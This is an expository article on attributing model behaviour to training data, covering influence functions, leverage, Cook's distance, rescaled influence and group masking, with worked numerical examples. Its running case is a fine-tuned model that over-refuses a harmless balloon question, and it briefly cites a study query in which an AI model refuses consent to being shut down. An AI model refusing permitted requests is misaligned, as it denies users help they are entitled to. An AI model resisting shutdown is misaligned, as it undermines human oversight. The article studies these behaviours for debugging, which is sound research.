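# Why a few training points dominate the attribution of model behavior, and what robust statistics offers

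## What does it mean to attribute a model's behavior to its training data?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a trained model. An example might be a passage of text, a labelled image, or a prompt paired with a reply. When a model does something unexpected, an attribution method scores every example, and developers treat the highest-scoring ones as the most likely sources. They use these scores to debug models, find mislabelled or poisoned data, and decide what to train on next. The best-known scoring rule is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to study how easily a few observations can distort an estimate.

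### From a refusal to a number

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. That is, they trained the existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples, consisting of 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 safety examples with refusals. The resulting model refused to explain how to blow up a house, as intended, but it also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and advised caution when handling balloons. Attributing the balloon refusal to the training data means identifying which of the 1,280 examples caused it.

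Kim and Kim tested the effect of the safety replies as a group. They rewrote all 256, dropping the stock apology and keeping the explanation of the danger, and trained the model again. On one set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the share the model answered rose from 39% to 71%, with little change in how often it obeyed harmful requests. The original wording of the replies, taken together, had therefore caused many of the refusals. The experiment doesn't show whether all 256 replies contributed about equally or a dozen had most of the effect. Attribution to single examples is an attempt to find out.

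A *training example* $z$ is one item the model learns from, such as a prompt with its reply. The model's *parameters* $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. The *loss* $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters fits the example; for a language model, it is usually the negative log-probability of the reply. The *gradient* $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

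We also have to express the behavior as a number, which a *behavior function* $f(\theta)$ computes from the model. For the balloon question, it could be the log-odds of refusal, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model refuses. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that most earlier work used the model's loss on a chosen text, called the query. Attribution scores explain a behavior only as far as the chosen number tracks it. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability of the words "I can't" to represent refusal and scored 200 fine-tuning pairs against it. That log-probability was very low even for prompts the model did refuse (the cut-offs that best separated refusal from compliance lay between about −26 and −28), presumably because the model often refuses in other words.

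With $f$ in hand, the natural measure of an example's contribution is the *leave-one-out effect*: remove the example, retrain, and see how much the behavior function changes,

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the parameters learned from all the data and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ those learned without $z$. For the balloon model this would take 1,280 fine-tuning runs, which is expensive but imaginable. For pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, it is out of the question. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked with an eight-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 365 million passages. Leave-one-out would mean pretraining that model 365 million times.

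### The influence function

The way around retraining is to change an example's weight by a tiny amount instead of removing it, because calculus can then predict the result. Suppose training finds the parameters that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

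At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures its curvature. The chain rule then carries the change in parameters over to the behavior:

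$$I_f(z) = \frac{d f(\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence function. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the leave-one-out effect is approximately $-I_f(z)/n$.

The mean is a simple example of the formula. Take ten measurements, nine equal to 10 and one equal to 110, and let the "model" be a single number $\theta$ fitted with the loss $\frac12(y-\theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 20. If the behavior function is $\theta$ itself, the formula reduces to $y-\hat\theta$, so the outlier scores 90 and each of the other measurements scores −10. The formula predicts that deleting the outlier will lower the mean by 9, when it actually falls by 10, but it still ranks the points correctly. The outlier's score grows without limit as its value grows.

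In a larger model, each factor has a different role. The example's own gradient, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, measures how the example pushes on the parameters. This push is close to zero if the model already fits the example well, whatever the example's subject. The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, adjusts the push to account for the rest of the data. It shrinks the push in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving that way would worsen the fit to many other examples, and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. The last factor, $\nabla f$, measures how sensitive the behavior is to each parameter, so even a large shift in parameters irrelevant to refusal adds nothing to the attribution.

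Koh and Liang checked that the factors are necessary using a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the training-loss term, many examples with almost no real influence got high scores. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, although many of them hurt. Only $\nabla f$ depends on the query. The other two factors combine into $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, which is the same vector for a given example whatever the query.

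Published papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang take $f$ to be the loss on a test example, so a positive score marks a training example as harmful. Sindlinger and colleagues define the score by reducing an example's weight, which flips the sign. This report uses the sign convention in the formula above, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) also uses, with $f$ defined so that larger values mean more of the behavior. **A positive score means that more weight on the example strengthens the behavior**, so removing the example should weaken it.

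### How practical methods approximate it

The formula cannot be applied directly to a large network because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, which is about $6\times10^{19}$ entries for eight billion parameters. Practical methods differ mainly in what they substitute for the Hessian.

Plain gradient similarity treats the Hessian as the identity matrix and scores an example by how well a training step on it lines up with the direction that raises the behavior function. This takes little compute, but it omits the correction for the other training data that Koh and Liang found necessary.

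EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the curvature of each network layer separately from two much smaller matrices, one describing the signals entering the layer and the other the gradients at its output. It then re-estimates the strength of the curvature along each resulting direction. Grosse and colleagues used it on language models of up to 52 billion parameters, where older iterative solvers might need thousands of steps for a single query. In one query, an AI assistant refuses consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the top-scoring training text was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. For a model of 810 million parameters, the top texts shared only phrases such as "continue existing" with the query, and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution.

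Other methods compress the gradients. TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, uses a random matrix to project each gradient to a shorter vector, and solves the resulting problem as a logistic regression, averaging over several trained models. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK can fail to distinguish truly influential examples from unrelated ones if the projection is too short. TrackStar (Chang and colleagues) also projects gradients, to 65,536 numbers each, then corrects them for curvature and rescales them to the same length before comparing them. Even with this compression, the index for their 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

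### What the formula answers in a neural network

The derivation assumed that the training loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that the Hessian there has an inverse. All three assumptions usually fail for neural networks. Many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. At the stopping point, the loss may be flat in some directions, which leaves the Hessian without an inverse, or it may curve downward in some directions.

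The usual repair replaces $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and so has no negative curvature. It also applies damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ along the diagonal so that the inverse exists. The repaired formula always yields a score, but it leaves open what that score measures.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the disagreement between influence scores and retraining into five parts. The first arises because retraining from a fresh start can end at a different minimum from the one the finished model occupies. The second comes from damping, which holds the parameters near where they were. The third arises because retraining an unfinished model changes it partly through additional training, which has nothing to do with the missing example.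 The other two are approximation errors, from treating the model's response as linear and from solving the equations inexactly. The first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement across image classifiers, small language models and several other tasks.

Their conclusion was that the formula gives a good answer to a nearby question, which they named the *proximal Bregman response function*. Start from the finished parameters $\theta^s$ and solve

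$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, penalizes changes in the model's output on example $i$ from that of the finished model. The last term penalizes changes in the parameters. The question is then whether the finished model would refuse more if we nudged it to fit this example slightly better while keeping its other predictions and its parameters roughly in place. The derivative of the nudged parameters with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$ is $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$, which is the repaired formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats the damped score as an exact influence on a different object, the nudged model.

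The measurements roughly support this. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three alternatives for five network designs, using handwritten digits. Rank correlations with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.08 to 0.12, so there was no agreement. They ranged from −0.51 to 0.58 for retraining from the finished parameters, and from 0.52 to 0.99 for the proximal Bregman response. The study removed only 20 random examples per network, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the contrast is too large for the small sample to explain. Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 with retraining for a small convolutional network. However, they retrained from the existing parameters and tested the 100 examples with the largest scores, and large effects are easier to predict than the tiny effects of random examples.

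Influence scores that accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response, rather than the leave-one-out effect, are probably still fairly reliable for finding mislabelled data. Their reliability is less clear when a developer deletes the top-scored examples and fine-tunes again, because that relies on the leave-one-out effect. Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against the proximal Bregman response and left open how well that response captures what happens in training. They expect it to miss large reorganizations of a network. The leave-one-out effect itself also varies with the randomness of training.

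### A measure of fragility put to a new use

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the derivative of an estimator with respect to the data to judge how far a small contamination could move the estimate. A large influence was a warning that the estimator might not be robust. The estimators he discussed included trimmed means, which discard the most extreme observations. In ordinary least squares, a single outlier can move the fit arbitrarily far. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives an example in which one outlier among points along a rising line turns the fit almost perpendicular to the rest of the data.

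Koh and Liang brought the same derivative into machine learning to explain models' predictions, and a large influence became a reason to call a training example a cause of the model's behavior. That inference is sometimes correct. In one test, they trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict hospital readmission, after removing most of the young children so that three of the four left had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children. For one such error, the four children in the training data, who had caused it, were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

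Lists from large language models are often harder to believe. Chang and colleagues report that when scores are computed from gradients without rescaling them to a common length, outlying examples with large gradients rank near the top for many queries, and long passages irrelevant to the fact in question often rank high. With rescaling, they still found entirely irrelevant top results, but in relatively few cases. The four children led their list because the error concerned children. Without rescaling, the same few odd examples can head the lists for queries as unrelated as ones about a city, a musician and a car company, and it is much harder to see how one rambling web page could be a main source of a model's answers about all three.

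## What makes a single training point influential?

A training example has a large influence when the model fits it badly, when little other data constrains the model near it, or both. In linear regression, a short formula gives the exact effect of deleting an example and separates these two causes. With one change, the formula also applies to logistic regression, the simplest model of a yes-or-no choice such as whether to refuse a request.

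### Leverage and the hat matrix

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from a list of inputs $x$ by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. Put the inputs of all $n$ examples in the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels in a vector $y$. With $d$ coefficients, least squares chooses

$$\hat\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

and the predictions for the training examples are

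$$\hat y = X\hat\beta = Py, \qquad P = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

Statisticians call $P$ the *hat matrix* because it turns $y$ into $\hat y$. (They usually write it as $H$, which here already stands for the Hessian.) Its diagonal entry $h_i=P_{ii}$ is the *leverage* of example $i$. Raising that example's label by 1 raises the model's prediction for it by $h_i$. Leverage ranges from 0, where the label has no effect on the example's own prediction, to 1, where the fit passes exactly through the label, whatever its value.

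The leverages always add up to the number of coefficients, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) explains, so their average is $d/n$. They depend only on the inputs and not on the labels. For a straight line with an intercept, the leverage is

$$h_i = \frac1n + \frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2},$$

which grows with the square of the example's distance from the mean. With several inputs, direction matters as well. The same distance produces more leverage along a direction in which the examples barely vary, because the others do little there to hold the fit in place. An example can therefore have high leverage through an unusual combination of values, even if each value is ordinary.

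The other ingredient is the *residual*, $e_i=y_i-\hat y_i$. Residuals understate how unusual a high-leverage example is, because the example has already drawn the fit toward itself. Let $m_i$ be the prediction of a model trained without example $i$. Adding the example closes a fraction $h_i$ of the gap between $m_i$ and the label, which leaves $e_i=(1-h_i)(y_i-m_i)$. Dividing the residual by $1-h_i$ therefore recovers the error that the model would have made had it never seen the example. The same division appears in the exact change in the coefficients when we delete the example:

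$$\hat\beta_{-i}-\hat\beta = -\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The influence function gives the same formula without the denominator. With the loss $\frac12(y-x^\top\beta)^2$, the example's gradient is $-x_ie_i$ and the Hessian of the summed loss is $X^\top X$, so the first-order prediction for deletion is $-(X^\top X)^{-1}x_ie_i$. This is the residual multiplied by a term that depends on the position of the inputs. The true effect is larger by a factor of $1/(1-h_i)$.

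### One odd point among a hundred

A line through the origin fitted to 100 points at $(1,1)$ and one at $(10,0)$ has a slope of $\sum xy/\sum x^2 = 100/200 = 0.5$. Without the point at $(10,0)$, the slope would be 1. That point has a leverage of $10^2/200 = 0.5$ and a residual of −5, because the line predicts 5 where the label is 0. The influence function predicts that deleting the point will raise the slope by $10\times5/200 = 0.25$. The slope actually rises by 0.5, which is the predicted change divided by one minus the leverage, $0.25/(1-0.5)$.

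Each of the hundred ordinary points has a leverage of 0.005, and deleting one lowers the slope by about 0.0025. The odd point therefore has about 200 times the effect of any other. At the fitted slope, its pull on the line balances the combined pull of the other hundred.

Moving the odd point shows how position and error combine.

| Odd point | Leverage | Residual | Predicted change in slope on deletion | True change |
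|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.0099 | −0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |
| (10, 0) | 0.50 | −5.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (100, 0) | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.99 |
| (10, 10) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The point at (10, 10) has high leverage but no influence, because it lies on the line fitted to the other points. In a simulated data set from a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, adding a point far outside the main cloud, but on its line, similarly moves the slope only from 1.96 to 2.00. Adding a different point, with unremarkable coordinates but off the line, moves it to 1.69.

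The points at (1, 0) and (100, 0) have the same residual and the same influence score. Deleting the point at (1, 0) would hardly change the line, while the point at (100, 0) has flattened it almost completely. For any odd point $(a,0)$ in this example with leverage $h$, the true effect of deletion is $h$ and the predicted effect is $h(1-h)$. The score is therefore highest at a leverage of 0.5 and falls toward zero as the point moves farther out, although the true effect keeps growing. In both cases the odd point still has the highest score, about a hundred times that of an ordinary point, so the score ranks it correctly and is wrong only about the size of its effect.

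### Cook's distance

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined the two ingredients into a single measure of how far the whole fit moves when an example is deleted:

$$D_i=\frac{t_i^2}{d}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i},\qquad t_i=\frac{e_i}{s\sqrt{1-h_i}},$$

where $s$ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise. The *studentized residual* $t_i$ is the residual divided by its standard error. Cook scaled the measure so that an analyst can compare it with the statistical uncertainty in the coefficients. A distance equal to the median of the matching F distribution, for example, means that deleting the example would move the estimate to the edge of its 50% confidence region. In an uncomplicated analysis, Cook wanted every example to stay well inside the 10% region.

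Cook gave four imaginary examples with leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and studentized residuals of 1, 1.7, 3 and 5.2. Deleting any one of them would move the fit equally far, because $t_i^2h_i/(1-h_i)$ is 9 for each. In a regression with 27 examples and three coefficients, the deletion would move the estimate to the edge of its 95% confidence region. Cook thought an analyst could reject the two with the largest residuals as having outlying labels. The other two fit reasonably well, so the analyst would have to look at their inputs to see why they matter. Cook therefore recommended printing the studentized residual and the leverage ratio next to the distance.

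A Carnegie Mellon University lecture regresses economic mobility in American communities on the share of workers with short commutes. The ten largest studentized residuals belong mostly to small towns in North and South Dakota, where mobility was unusually high. Seven of those towns are also among the ten communities with the largest Cook's distances, along with Nome, Kotzebue and Bethel in Alaska. Kotzebue and Bethel are not among the ten largest residuals, but they have large Cook's distances because of their inputs: 86% and 91% of their workers have short commutes.

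Statisticians later proposed many similar measures. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, worked out how these measures are related and concluded that three of them, with some plots, are enough.

Cook also derived a version for a single prediction, which is closer to what data attribution needs. Suppose we care only about the prediction at some input $z$. The squared change in that prediction, measured against its own uncertainty, is

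$$D_i(z)=d\,D_i\,\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the estimated predictions at $z$ and at the example's own input $x_i$. The factor $dD_i$ is the same for every query, and only $\rho$ depends on what we ask about. An example can therefore rank high either because it is closely related to the query or because it moves the whole fit so much that a weak relation is enough. One of Cook's four examples, with $dD_i=9$ and a correlation of only 0.1 with the query, would score 0.09. An ordinary example with a leverage of 0.01 and a studentized residual of 3 would score about the same if it matched the query perfectly. This is how the same odd examples can head the lists for unrelated queries, and it is the reason for methods that divide each score by a measure of the example's self-influence.

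### From measurements to yes-or-no decisions

Logistic regression predicts the probability $p$ that a label $y$ is 1 rather than 0, taking $x^\top\theta$ as the log-odds. The gradient of its loss on one example is $(p-y)x$, so $p-y$ takes the place of the residual. Its magnitude cannot exceed 1, whereas a residual in linear regression is unbounded. A single wrong label can therefore have only a limited effect on the fit unless its inputs are also extreme. Even so, *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) described the fit as extremely sensitive to both outlying labels and extreme inputs.

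An example's contribution to the Hessian is $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, which gives the *generalized leverage*

$$h = p(1-p)\,x^\top H^{-1}x .$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss, not the average loss, so the formulas below need no factor of $1/n$. The factor $x^\top H^{-1}x$ measures how unusual the inputs are. The new factor, $p(1-p)$, peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and falls toward zero as the prediction becomes more confident, so leverage now depends on the model's prediction as well as on the inputs.

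To estimate the effect of deletion, we take one step of Newton's method from the fitted parameters toward the minimum of the loss without the example. The behavior function then changes by approximately

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i})-f(\hat\theta)\approx \nabla f^\top H^{-1}x\;\frac{p-y}{1-h}.$$

As in linear regression, the plain influence function gives the same expression without the $1-h$. The result is no longer exact, because the curvature changes as the parameters move.

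Now compare three examples with equally unusual inputs, $x^\top H^{-1}x=2$. To isolate the other factors, choose a behavior function for which $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}x=1$.

| Example | $p$ | $y$ | $\lvert p-y\rvert$ | Leverage $h$ | Plain score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| At the boundary | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
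| Confidently wrong | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The scores are absolute values. Deleting the near-boundary example has about the same effect as deleting the confidently wrong one, and about a hundred times the effect of deleting the confidently right one. The confidently wrong example scores high because its residual is large, even though it has almost no leverage. The near-boundary example has half that residual, but its leverage doubles the effect.

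The tie depends on how unusual the inputs are. With plenty of similar data, say $x^\top H^{-1}x=0.02$, the correction almost vanishes and the near-boundary example has about half the effect of the wrong one. At $x^\top H^{-1}x=3$, it has twice the wrong one's effect. Near-boundary examples therefore rank at the top mainly when few other examples resemble them. Even with plenty of similar data, though, they matter far more than examples the model already fits well.

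### Borderline requests and mislabelled refusals

Suppose that a fine-tuning set pairs each request with a reply that either refuses (label 1) or helps (label 0), and that a logistic regression on the model's internal features describes its choice. In one example, the reply refuses to explain how to make a pipe bomb, and the model already gives refusal a high probability. In another, the reply refuses to explain how to open a door without its key, where the model gives refusal a probability of about 50%. In a third, the reply refuses to explain how to boil an egg, where the model gives refusal a probability of only 1%. If the inputs are equally unusual, with $x^\top H^{-1}x=2$ as before, the door and egg examples will have nearly equal influence. Either could rank first when a developer looks for the training examples that led the model to refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon.

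The egg refusal is plainly an error, and the developer can correct it. The door refusal may be exactly what the developer intended. It may also be one of the few examples from which the model learns which requests of this kind to refuse, which would explain its high leverage. Deleting it to fix the balloon refusal would also change how the model handles requests about locked doors.

The one-step estimate of how much deleting an example changes its own log-odds is $x^\top H^{-1}x\,|p-y|/(1-h)$, which is 2 for the door request. The chance of refusal would fall from 50% to about 12%. The request was borderline only because the model was trained on it, since the rest of the data favored helping. For the egg request, the log-odds would also fall by about 2, but the chance of refusal would go from 1% to about 0.1%, which hardly any user would notice. The two examples are therefore about equally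 influential if the behavior function is measured in log-odds, but the door request is much more influential if it is measured in probability.

A language model complicates this comparison because it predicts a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The gradient for a reply is a sum over its tokens, each with its own $p-y$. Tokens that the model already expects add little. In a mislabelled refusal, most of the residual probably comes from the words that commit the reply to refusing. A long reply can also have a large gradient because it contains many mildly surprising words, even if it is labelled correctly. This may be one reason Chang and colleagues found long, irrelevant passages near the top of their unscaled lists.

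### Restoring the missing factor

The correction $1/(1-h)$ is old, but most attribution methods for large models leave it out. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed putting it back. For each example, they take the Newton step that would follow its deletion. The example contributes only $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ to the Hessian, and a standard identity for removing such a term gives

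$$\big(H-p(1-p)\,xx^\top\big)^{-1}x=\frac{H^{-1}x}{1-h}.$$

The corrected score is the ordinary influence multiplied by $1/(1-h)$, and requires no further matrix inversion. To estimate the effect of removing a group, Rubinstein and Hopkins add up the corrected scores of its members. A full Newton step for the whole group would usually be more accurate, but it needs a new inversion for every group. Its estimates also do not add up across examples, so one can't find a candidate for the most influential group simply by taking the highest-scoring examples.

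Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods on five two-way classification tasks: dogs versus fish, cats versus dogs, trucks versus cars, spam versus ordinary email, and natural versus artificial sounds. An existing neural network converted each image and sound into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. For the emails, they used word counts. A logistic regression then classified the items. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time, chosen at random, from clusters of similar examples, or from those with the highest influence scores. After each removal, they refitted the classifier and measured changes in its test predictions, test loss and loss on the original training set.

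The corrected scores closely matched the refitted models in nearly every case, while the plain scores typically predicted changes that were too small. The formula implies this, since the correction factor $1/(1-h)$ is always greater than 1. It also helps explain why influence scores often rank groups correctly while underestimating their effects, which had puzzled earlier researchers. If all the examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by about the same number and leaves the order unchanged, but the order can change if leverages vary. For cats and dogs, the plain scores ranked the removed groups incorrectly, while the corrected scores remained accurate.

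Rubinstein and Hopkins used film reviews to show that the two scores agree when there are many training examples per parameter. They used 512 features and up to 40,000 training examples. With the full set, the average leverage is at most $512/40{,}000$, or about 0.013, so the typical correction is around 1%. With fewer reviews, the accuracy of the plain scores fell much more than that of the corrected scores. The sound data had the same number of features but only 1,600 examples, which allows an average leverage of up to 0.32. At that leverage, the plain score underestimates the effect by about a third.

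The scores also agree under strong regularization, which penalizes large parameters during training. The penalty adds curvature that remains when an example is removed, so each example controls less of the fit. On the dog and fish images, which had more features than examples, the plain scores became accurate only when this penalty was strong. Rubinstein and Hopkins also found that the corrected scores estimated the effects of deliberately mislabelled examples much more accurately than the plain scores did.

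Their evidence comes entirely from logistic regression. They expect it to be a good guide to other models with many parameters, but they did not test neural networks trained end to end. Even in their tests, the corrected scores were visibly off for the sounds and for the smallest sets of film reviews. Adding up individual corrections also ignores how removed examples interact. The method's error bound is small only if different examples mostly push the parameters in different directions, but near-duplicates push them in similar directions.

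*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* reports that the designers of TRAK, a widely used attribution method, dropped the $1-h$ correction from their formula because leaving it out hardly affected performance. The correction probably matters little because TRAK compresses each gradient to far fewer numbers than there are training examples, which keeps the average leverage small. But the compression also loses information, so low leverage in the compressed model does not guarantee low leverage in the original network.

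### When no single point dominates

If the data are well behaved, no example can have a large effect. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* proves limits on the true leave-one-out effect for a class of models that includes logistic regression and simple neural networks. Ignoring logarithmic and similar small factors, the largest effect that any of the $n$ training examples can have on the model's output is about

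$$\frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}{n}\ \text{ for any query, and }\ \frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert}{n}\ \text{ for a query unrelated to the training data,}$$

where $\lVert\theta^*\rVert$ is the length of the true parameter vector. If that length stays fixed, the maximum effect shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The theorem also allows the length to grow with the data. In the extreme case, where $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$ is nearly as large as $n$, the limit for an arbitrary query says very little, while the limit for an unrelated query still shrinks at roughly $1/\sqrt n$. Some example will always come first in a ranking, but under these conditions removing it would make little difference to an unrelated query.

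The same work includes a simulation of a three-way classifier with 200 parameters, which measured the true effect of deleting each example. Deletion affected the model's output on the deleted example far more than its output on unrelated ones. The 5th percentile of the effects on the deleted example was 0.11 in log-odds, above the 95th percentile of the effects on unrelated examples, 0.067. Influence in such a model is mostly local, so the list of top examples should change from one query to the next. If the same odd passages keep appearing in a language model's lists, that suggests that its training data, or the approximations behind the scores, do not meet the theorem's conditions.

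One of those conditions is that extreme inputs and gradients are about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution. The point at $(10,0)$ violates this condition because it lies ten times as far out as every other point. Web text probably does too, because it mixes ordinary prose with very long documents, tables and corrupted pages.

Another condition is that the training data constrain the model about equally well in every direction. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains a single request in Welsh, and one coefficient applies only to Welsh. In a regression without regularization, that request has a leverage of exactly 1. Without the request, the data would not constrain the coefficient at all. The model fits the request's label perfectly, so the residual and the plain influence score are both zero. The corrected score is zero divided by zero, and Cook warned that Cook's distance is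 essentially undefined in such cases. With regularization, the leverage falls below 1 and the scores become finite, but the model's treatment of Welsh still depends mostly on one example.

The main theorem also assumes more training examples than parameters, but Kim and Kim's model had about six million times as many parameters as fine-tuning examples. Even if every token counts as a separate observation, the data leave nearly all directions in parameter space unconstrained. Starting from a pretrained model and stopping early keep the parameters from moving far, which lowers each example's leverage by an amount that is hard to measure.

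Practical influence methods damp the Hessian, which also lowers the leverage that the formula computes but does not change how the model was trained. Heavy damping can therefore hide an example whose influence comes from lying in a rare direction. It does not lower the ranking of an example with a large gradient, because under heavy damping the score depends mostly on the gradient's length and its alignment with the query.

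## How can several points hide one another's influence?

A group of examples can control a model's behavior even though deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, because the others remain in the data and keep the fit nearly the same. Statisticians call this *masking*. In the opposite error, *swamping*, outliers distort the fit so badly that ordinary examples look influential. Leave-one-out effects, and the influence functions that approximate them, are open to both errors because they consider the removal of only one example at a time. The alternative is to look for the *most influential set*, the group of a given size whose joint removal changes the behavior function most, but this set is much harder to find.

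### Five odd points instead of one

If the earlier line through the origin is fitted to 100 points at $(1,1)$ and five points at $(10,0)$ instead of one, its slope is $100/600=0.167$. Deleting one of the five raises the slope to $100/500=0.2$, a change of 0.033. Deleting all five raises it to 1, a change of 0.833. With only one point at $(10,0)$, deleting it changed the slope by 0.5. The four extra points make the fit worse, but they also cut the apparent importance of each point at $(10,0)$ by a factor of 15.

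| Odd points left | Slope | Change from the last deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The leverage correction does not help much here. Each odd point has a leverage of 1/6, so the correction raises the plain influence estimate of 0.028 to 0.033, the true effect of deleting that point alone. But the five separate effects add up to only 0.167, a fifth of the effect of deleting all five points together. A group has *joint influence* when its effect exceeds the sum of its members' separate effects, as it does here.

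Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the general rule for copies in linear regression. If $c$ identical examples each have leverage $h$, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } c}{\text{effect of deleting one}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

With $c=5$ and $h=1/6$, the ratio is 25. The leverages of $c$ copies sum to at most 1, so each is at most $1/c$, and the ratio grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$.

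Near-duplicates in training corpora create the same situation. The same press release or licence text appears on many websites, and fine-tuning sets often contain dozens of replies written to one template. Such examples have nearly the same gradient, so any one of them is redundant while the rest remain. Kim and Kim's 256 safety replies opened with the same stock apology. Deleting one would leave 255 others, so each could have a tiny leave-one-out effect even though rewriting all of them changed the model a great deal. In the earlier example, a lone request in Welsh had a leverage of 1, but five near-identical ones would have about 0.2 each, and none would stand out.

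Swamping is clearest when an outlier is extreme. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1, added one point a million units out in both x and y, and fitted a line with an intercept. The fitted slope was nearly 1, and deleting the outlier restored a slope of nearly −1. Yet the influence function ranked an ordinary point above the outlier, because the outlier had pulled the line so close to itself that its residual was almost zero.

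In the last section's one-coefficient examples, the outlier always had the highest score, however far out it lay. This is no longer guaranteed when the model has a second coefficient. Huang and colleagues prove that as the outlier moves away, its score then falls to zero, while an ordinary point's score can approach a nonzero value. Computing the exact effect of deleting each point individually identifies a single outlier but fails when there are two. If a pair of points moves outward together, the sum of their exact individual effects tends to zero, whatever their joint effect is.

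### Removed score and remaining curvature

For a regression with one coefficient, the effect of deleting any group $S$ has a short exact formula. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write it as

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_ie_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2},$$

where $e_i$ is the residual in the full fit. It follows from the fact that least squares makes the products $x_ie_i$ add up to zero. Deleting $S$ upsets the balance by exactly the sum in the numerator. The slope then has to move until the remaining products balance again, and each unit of movement changes their sum by $\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2$. The numerator is the score removed with the group. The denominator is the curvature that remains, which is the Hessian of the summed loss without the group.

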